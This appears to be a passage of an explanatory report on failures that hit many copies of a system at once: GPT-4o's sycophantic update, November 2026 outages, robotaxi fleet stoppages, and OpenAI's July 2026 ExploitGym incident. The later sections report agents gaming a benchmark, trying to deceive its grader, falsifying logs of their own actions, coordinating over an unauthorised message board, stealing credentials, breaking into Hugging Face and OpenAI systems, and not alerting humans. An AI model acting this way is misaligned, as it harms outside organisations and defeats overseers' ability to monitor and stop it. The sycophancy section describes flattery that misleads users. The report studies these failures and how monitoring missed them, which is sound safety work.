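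An invented example shows how a small change in the weighting can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and the thumbs ratings have 30%, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.71 to 0.69. At 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The two answers tie when the thumbs ratings have a third of the weight.

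The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The thumbs-up signal is therefore a likely contributor but not a proven cause.

### The tests that passed

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

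The company then gave the new version to a small number of users, in a kind of staged release, and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged their reactions partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback it had just used in training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on this test.

The most useful warning came from OpenAI's expert testers. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good metrics and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such concerns, even when the metrics look good.

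OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that every copy receives at the start of a session. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

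### Visible and silent failures

| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | GPT-4o, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Computers crashed | Answers became too agreeable |
| Where the copies ran | On customers' machines | On OpenAI's servers |
| Time to reach all users | Machines received it as they connected | About a day |
| From start of release to first remedy | 78 minutes | About three days |
| Restoring the old state | Days of work by hand | About 24 hours |

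Users notice a crash at once, and when thousands of machines stop within minutes, people can suspect a common cause without a statistical test. An over-agreeable answer is harder to detect because it looks like a normal answer, and the person who gets it may be especially unlikely to complain.

Suppose the old model gave a harmfully flattering answer in 2% of conversations and the new one did so in 6%. Someone who had ten conversations with the new model would still have a better than even chance of seeing none. But a company that graded 1,000 random conversations with each version would expect about 20 bad ones from the old model and 60 from the new, a difference far too large to be chance. The failure was silent mainly because OpenAI was not measuring it, and the hard part of catching such failures is deciding what to measure before anyone has complained.

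Once OpenAI knew about the problem, the similarity of the copies made it easier to fix, because one change to the shared instructions reached them all. CrowdStrike's customers, by contrast, had to repair each computer separately. But restoring the old model did not undo anything users had already done on the new one's advice. If it had encouraged someone to quit a job or stop a treatment, that person got no notice on Tuesday that the advice was bad. OpenAI names such risks in its two accounts but does not measure how many people were harmed, so the extent of the lasting harm is unknown.

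Silent failures can be hard to reverse, depending on where the model runs. If customers download a model and run it on their own machines, a change in its behaviour could take a long time to notice and repair. A company can also have trouble reversing a very visible failure even on its own servers, as Microsoft found in November 2026.

### A week of outages in November 2026

Microsoft's email service and many related products failed from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft traced the failure to a July update to its gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to the right service, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). Under heavy load, the update could make parts of a Windows process wait for one another until the server ran out of processing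 power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had focused its load tests on older machines with fewer cores.

The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then Microsoft's Teams traffic moved to the same gateways while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service. In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but in its final report (Microsoft, 2026) it cited planned maintenance instead and added that North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers such a combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

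Losing 14% of the servers raises the load on each of the others by about 16%. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to a healthy one, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours more than 80% were unresponsive. If all the traffic had moved to the remaining fifth, each server would have carried five times its usual load. Servers that came back failed again under the waiting traffic. Rules meant to keep the service running had also spread faults among AT&T's switches and Azure's clusters.

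CrowdStrike knew which file it had just sent, but the change Microsoft needed to reverse was months old. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing changes could not quickly reverse it, so its engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour of the Windows code.

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that radar and communications had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The problems began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, counted more than 12,000 cancelled flights. Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* later put the number at 16,000.

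The cause was a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the explanation the head of the FAA gave Congress on 1 December. Technicians had tried and failed to install the router in October. On their second attempt they forced the installation through, although a flaw in the fibre-optic line kept the router from working properly with the network. The router then sent out a flood of connection messages that overwhelmed older equipment. The contractor, L3Harris, instead stresses that two types of router were incompatible. Either way, the ground stop resulted from a planned upgrade to an old network and had nothing to do with a flaw found by AI.

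### Hurried patches and talk of rogue AI

Over the next few days, customers of several large US banks had trouble with their accounts, United Airlines briefly delayed flights, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes people online blaming an AI agent doomsday. *Fortune* ran a headline on 17 November saying bank accounts and airline tickets were under attack from rogue AI.

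Officials rejected the idea of an attack. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98% certain there had not been one. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that there was no sign the outages were related, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Nobody has produced evidence that an AI system caused any of these outages by acting against its operators' wishes.

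A more plausible theory is that AI contributed indirectly. AI models are finding security flaws in software much faster than people did, so companies have to install many more fixes, and a rushed fix can break something. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

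The evidence that such patches caused the bank and NSA outages is decent but limited. The *Washington Sun*, citing three unnamed sources, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the patches were to blame, but Stanciuc notes that her outlet had not verified the story. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini much the same. Both reports may well come from the same private conversations, so they may not be fully independent. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, which is consistent with a bad patch but doesn't prove there was one. As of 18 November, the NSA had not publicly given a cause.

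Tangermann's headline, which attributes "the massive outages" in general to AI, is therefore too broad. It doesn't fit the FAA's router problem, and Microsoft's explanation of its email failure doesn't depend on AI either. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades. Downdetector, which collects users' reports of problems, received nearly 6 million from the United States in seven days, the most in a year, but it recorded only three major outages in 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

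If the patch theory is right for the banks and the NSA, their failures had a common cause that testing each copy of an AI model separately would not reveal. The model doesn't have to run inside the systems that fail. It finds flaws in software that many organisations use, and those organisations all rush to fix the flaws in the same few weeks, cutting their testing short to do it. CrowdStrike's pattern files also existed so that the company could respond quickly to attackers.

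Slower patching gives attackers more time to exploit a known flaw while a company tests the fix. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. However, attackers were known to have exploited only 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws that researchers and companies disclosed in 2026, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in The Straits Times. Most of the patches could probably have waited for proper testing, but no one knew in advance which flaws attackers would exploit.

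## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together: San Francisco in 2025 and Wuhan in 2026

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. By evening, driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, were stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on. Nearly all of them could still drive, but many were waiting for a person to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the people who answer these requests had received far too many.

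On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. The cause is much less clear than that of the 2025 San Francisco stoppage.

### A question at every dark light

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote operator and waits for the answer before going. The operator sends the car advice but does not steer it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, and the car then usually proceeds.

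Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement from three days after the blackout, says the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the driving rule mostly worked.

The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission with the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

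| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cope with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
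| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and steps up efforts to park its cars or call them back |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |
| 21 December | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, is the number of stops, not cars. Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary delays, such as waiting behind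 another stationary car, so the number of stops caused by dark traffic signals is unknown.

SFMTA, the city's transport agency, found 42 separate reports of trouble with robotaxis that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. It also says it cannot easily distinguish the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout.

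### How a queue takes over a fleet

Operators can fall behind quickly in a blackout. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars are driving and each sends six help requests an hour, for a total of 4,800. Thirty operators who take a minute per request can clear 1,800 an hour, so the backlog starts growing by 3,000 requests an hour.

It cannot grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car asks nothing new. The queue settles when the cars that are still moving ask exactly as many questions as the operators can answer. Three hundred moving cars ask 1,800 questions an hour, so the other 500 are standing still:

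Waiting cars = 800 − 1,800/6 = 500

The operators answer 30 cars a minute, so each of the 500 waits about 17 minutes. The queue has already reached about 475 cars after half an hour.

In this example, the operators can keep up as long as each car sends no more than 2.25 requests an hour. At three requests an hour, 200 cars are waiting. A threshold like this could explain why Waymo noticed little trouble for five hours and then a great deal. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that requests increased by evening as the cars reached more dark intersections, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

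If each car sends one request an hour on a normal day, independently of the other cars, the total is about 800 requests an hour and will rarely be more than 85 above or below that. Thirty operators are then idle more than half the time, and a manager who looked only at normal days might well decide that 20 would be enough. A fleet of 80,000 cars with independent problems would need a margin of only about 1% above its average load, compared with about 11% for 800 cars. Spare operators therefore seem more wasteful as the fleet grows, although a joint failure would require several times the usual number.

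It is hard to say how close this is to Waymo's real staffing. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* puts Waymo's whole fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each assistant. But if the 70 includes everyone on the payroll, fewer were working at any one time. Waymo declined to give the ratio at a hearing in March.

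The example also ignores where the cars were on the street. Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend a minute on a car that cannot move until the one in front does. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suspected that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of operators would alone. Other experts had guessed that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Waymo's account supports the queue explanation, but it does not describe how the company ordered its requests.

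### The telephone line was full as well

First responders have a special number for reaching Waymo when one of its cars is in the way. During the blackout, between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. The line had also failed during an emergency the previous June, when five calls totaling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

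Dispatchers had little time to spare because they received 3,978 emergency calls that day, about 40% more than average, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. Most of the calls were unrelated to robotaxis. A blackout traps people in lifts and sets off fire alarms at the same time as it stalls cars, so the streets were blocked when ambulances and fire engines most needed to get through. An estimate of the harm based on how often one stalled car gets in an ambulance's way on an average day would have been much too low.

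Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. In the invented example, the operators could keep up if 500 of the 800 cars left the road, but those cars would first have to drive somewhere, perhaps passing more dark traffic lights and sending the operators more questions. This is probably part of why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Waymo could have acted earlier, when fewer cars were in the queue. It told the supervisors that it waited because the electricity company's forecasts of when the power would return were too optimistic and because Waymo's own rules favoured getting passengers to their destinations.

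### Fewer questions

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. The company can also mark part of a city as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so they ask less often. In the invented example, cutting requests from six an hour per car to two would reduce the total from 4,800 an hour to 1,600, which the 30 operators could handle without a backlog. Answering all 4,800 would take 80 operators.

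When cars stop requesting confirmation at dark intersections, people lose a chance to catch mistakes. If the shared driving software misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, the cars will repeat the mistake all over the city. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that such mistakes are rare, but operators approved an unknown number of those crossings. Floods and earthquakes would also give cars reasons to request confirmation that a map of blackouts wouldn't address. Waymo told the supervisors that it was also training more staff for the emergency line and sorting problems by urgency, which should help in any kind of emergency.

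Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". The shortage was in operations, as he said, but the software determined when the cars requested help and where they waited, so it is hard to separate the software from the operational failure completely.

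### What California did

San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis because California holds that power. The state's two regulators, the Public Utilities Commission and the Department of Motor Vehicles, looked into the incident, and the department said it was writing rules for remote drivers. At a conference before the commission on 9 January, covered in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo would not say how many times its cars had stalled. It treated the number as a trade secret but disclosed it three weeks later.

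In the same filing, Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its new rules. San Francisco disagreed. It asked the state to make each company write an emergency plan, consult local agencies about it and take part in exercises, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, also want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. This seems sensible, because the risk to a city from a joint stop depends on how many cars stop, and a permit based on how safely one car drives would not account for that.

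Waymo apologised at the supervisors' hearing on 2 March. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) noted that in early May the United States still had no federal law on the safety of self-driving vehicles.

### Stopped on the ring road

Wuhan is one of the main cities for Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police there began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads. The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) describes a video in which a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. Some passengers remained in the cars for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but people did not want to step into fast traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos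 showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His app showed the trip as still active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, he heard a recorded message that attributed the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its in-car emergency system responded. The trip should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

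Other passengers found it easier or harder to reach a person. One waited ten minutes for staff after the screen showed a five-minute wait, then pressed the emergency button and got an answer within about 20 seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Another pressed the button repeatedly but was cut off each time, and he had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Apollo Go's support staff seem to have been a bottleneck in Wuhan too, but the queue there formed after the cars had stopped and did not cause the stop.

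### A cause that Baidu has not explained

Wuhan's police blamed a "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a driving software failure. The recorded message and the customer service staff who spoke of a network fault support his explanation. So does the number of cars that stopped together, since a lost connection can affect many cars at once, wherever they are and whatever is in front of them.

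This evidence is fairly thin, because the company sent the messages while it was still dealing with the emergency, and Zhu was reasoning from the pattern of the failure. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who thought either cloud communication or a weakness in the system's algorithms could have made the cars make a "safe stop". A bad update would also stop many cars together. Nobody has confirmed or ruled out a fault in the driving software.

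On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. Other robotaxi companies therefore cannot check whether their own cars have the same weakness.

Chinese authorities responded much more strongly than those in the United States. Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan. In April three national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out safety reviews, and China stopped issuing new permits, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. Companies across the industry could not add cars to their fleets, start new trials or expand to more cities (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu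 outage Bloomberg News reports*). The reviews ended in late June, and by 24 July, about three months after the permit freeze began, some cities were gradually issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), which also cites unnamed sources.

Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan in early August, avoiding the busy centre. That month China published a compulsory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that a draft traffic law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations that occur while a car is driving itself. It is unclear how much the Wuhan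 stoppage influenced either measure.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A robotaxi that is unsure is usually right to stop, because other drivers can go around it and someone soon helps it. When a hundred stop at once, there may be no way around them and not enough people to help. The designers of AT&T's switches and Ariane 5's reference units similarly assumed that only one machine at a time would need to go out of service.

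This problem was known before either incident. *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive* describes how nearly 60 cars run by Cruise, then part of General Motors, lost contact with the company's servers in San Francisco on 28 June 2022 and were stuck for long periods. It was at least the fourth such loss of contact in about two months.

Better staffing would have helped in San Francisco, where the cars could reach the operators' queue, but not in Wuhan if the cars there had lost their connection. A car therefore needs a way to reach safety without help. Zhu thinks cars in trouble should pull over. Smith says a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not deserve the label "level 4", the industry's term for cars that need no human to take over.

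Pulling over works less well as more cars do it, because each needs roadside space, and an elevated road may have very little. An operator could reduce the number of cars that need to pull over by automatically pausing new trips once a certain share of the fleet is waiting, much as Azure's clusters froze themselves in 2012. In San Francisco, the worry is an earthquake, which could cut power and mobile connections together and start fires. The city wants companies to plan how they would clear evacuation routes quickly, and a fleet that needs an operator's answer before it moves could not do that.

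## The OpenAI agents that joined one attack in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. They may have acted together because copies of one model have the same tendencies, or because the behaviour spread from one agent to the next.

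The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which published its own technical report the same day as theirs.

### A test with impossible tasks

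The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a target program with one specified flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some for several days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, running without its usual cybersecurity filters.

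Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved.

Agents with impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat, and one place they could look was an internal server that supplied software packages. All the agents used this server, which did not keep their activity separate. At about 11 p.m. UTC on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

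Within hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and assumed that a grader would check how they had obtained the flags, so hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive it. As far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, OpenAI used no such grader, and the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags. They had all read the same paper and repeated the same assumption to one another, so their agreement was no evidence that the assumption was true.

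### From one discovery to a joint attack

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 11 p.m. | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
| 10 July, 9:41 a.m. | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and posts them |
| 11 July, 4:38 a.m. | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to return private data |
| 11 July, 8 to 9 a.m. | More agents join the attack than in any other hour |
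| 11 July, 4:07 p.m. | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 1:30 a.m. | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 p.m. | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 5:37 p.m. | OpenAI begins to stop the test |
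| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

(OpenAI's own table puts the first entry on the board at 4:01 p.m. on 8 July. That was probably a trial entry, since the agent that posted the request for help had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could write to the server.)

Until 11 July, most agents on the board were working on several different schemes to fool the grader. Agents attacked Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier runs or other clues to how the grader worked. After one agent got private data out of Hugging Face and another reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds dropped what they were doing and joined the attack, and the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. According to OpenAI, the agents went from their first command on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in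 less than 13 hours.

Nobody has explained why so many agents stopped at 1:30 the next morning. They came from two batches with different starting times, so they probably had not all used up their budgets at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs. That process was presumably not a response to the attack, which OpenAI did not discover for another eight days.

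This removed most of the agents, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators, but the attack continued. OpenAI's table shows the remaining agents collecting more credentials on the afternoon of 12 July and downloading Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July. The attack on Hugging Face ended when the company cut off their access.

### Eleven days before anyone stopped the test

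The agents had been on the board for almost 54 hours when they first obtained private data from Hugging Face. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. If it had received an alert at the first message and responded at the same speed, it would have acted about two days before the breach.

Agents in the same kind of test set off the 19 July alert by starting to break into OpenAI's own systems, not by attacking Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had replaced after the break-in.

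OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, agents in training left one another notes on the package server, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents sent the server so much traffic that it failed. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. It rebuilt the server, closed the route they had used and resumed the tests on 7 July, but a new message board appeared the next day.

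OpenAI detected parts of the problem, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand what those parts meant. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for incidents at the time. Someone looking for a security breach would naturally concentrate on the vulnerability in the server, but repairing it did not remove the agents' tendency to look for vulnerabilities and tell each other about them.

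OpenAI has since extended the automatic monitoring of its agents' written reasoning. The company estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Under a new rule, staff who are paged about an alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knight Capital had no such rule in 2012, and its technicians searched for the fault while the orders kept going out.

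### Why nearly all of them joined

Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. For 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI model classified the reasons in their written reasoning, and an agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
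| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, three-quarters of the agents joined the attack without anyone assigning them to it, and they already had a use for what it might find.

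Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated. One that went ahead gave the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". The first reason would also apply to an agent working alone, but the second depends on the board.

One agent refused to join after working out that another agent was probably behind a Hugging Face account that had uploaded malicious datasets. It called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents did not join, but Wijk and colleagues describe no other outright refusal, and the rest may have been busy or close to finishing. A different agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using the stolen credentials.

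Agents could also restrain one another through the board. One agent that had gained access to an e-mail account asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed.

No agent in the transcripts alerted a human. Between three and six considered it but decided against it, for reasons such as that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Among a thousand people in the same position, at least a few would probably tell somebody. At least for these models, the lack of reports is a bad sign for operators who hope that some copies will report the misconduct of others.

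### Common disposition or contagion

There is good evidence that the agents shared a disposition. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 22% that no model had ever solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Even before they had been in contact, copies reacted to these impossible tasks in the same way, by searching the package server for a way to cheat.

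Agents also invented the same things separately. Some were already using a different message board when another agent, unaware of it, started the main one. Agents had built other boards in May and June. In May, agents on unrelated work also used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

OpenAI attributes part of this disposition to training. It had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to improvise other channels when the tool was off. This behaviour sometimes earned a reward, so training strengthened it. In one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply.

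The case for contagion rests on the timing, because hundreds of agents are very unlikely to have independently chosen the same company on the same morning. A shared board can greatly increase the number of agents that attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 isolated agents each have a 1% chance of finding a way into a company's systems. On average, five will succeed. If they share a board and 90% of them adopt whatever works, there is a 99% chance that at least one will find a way in, and then about 450 will attack.

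Something close to this comparison happened within the incident. The agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, again to fool the grader. At least three found a way independently, and their methods did not spread. Another then posted a method with ready-made code on the board, and the agents kept improving it. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. Three probably underestimates how many agents would have succeeded alone, because none needed to find its own method once the code was posted. Even so, the board must have multiplied the number that succeeded several times over.

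Contagion also spread to agents that ran later and to agents of another model. On 19 July, copies of a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. They could have done this even if the earlier agents had stopped running days before. To end a contagious failure among agents, an operator therefore has to clean up what the agents wrote as well as shut them down.

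Disposition probably explains why so many agents were ready to join, and contagion probably explains why they all attacked the same target at the same time. Any more precise split between the two causes would be guesswork. Researchers could learn more by running the same tasks with every agent truly isolated and counting how many attack an outside company.

The 90% figure applies only to agents that had already found the board, not to copies in general. Those agents had found it mostly because they were looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the board. Some of the agents that didn't use it had tasks they could solve, and OpenAI found that agents with less room to reason were less likely to take part.

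### Limits of the investigation

The evidence is also limited because nearly all of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, so Wijk and colleagues had no comparison group of agents that never found it. Their coverage of the board's users was good. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their data. But they could not question the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, and their data ended on 13 July, before the break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

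Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too many for the three investigators to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the two models in the attack. These copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the copies were deliberately lying but could not rule it out. A copy that checks another copy may have the flaw it is supposed to find, which is the same weakness as in Ariane 5's backup unit.

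OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

### Replaying the act

Later the same month, agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI ran the test 122 times with several models, and agents did this in 10 runs, or about 8%. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The technical paper that Willison quotes dates the activity to 25 to 28 July and reports no known harm. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and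 Scientific American reports that the project's human maintainer rejected it.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so here too detection took longer than the response. The failure could also have spread from one agent to others. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one Mythos 5 agent left its account details in a public place for other agents on the same test, and later added instructions for coordinating.

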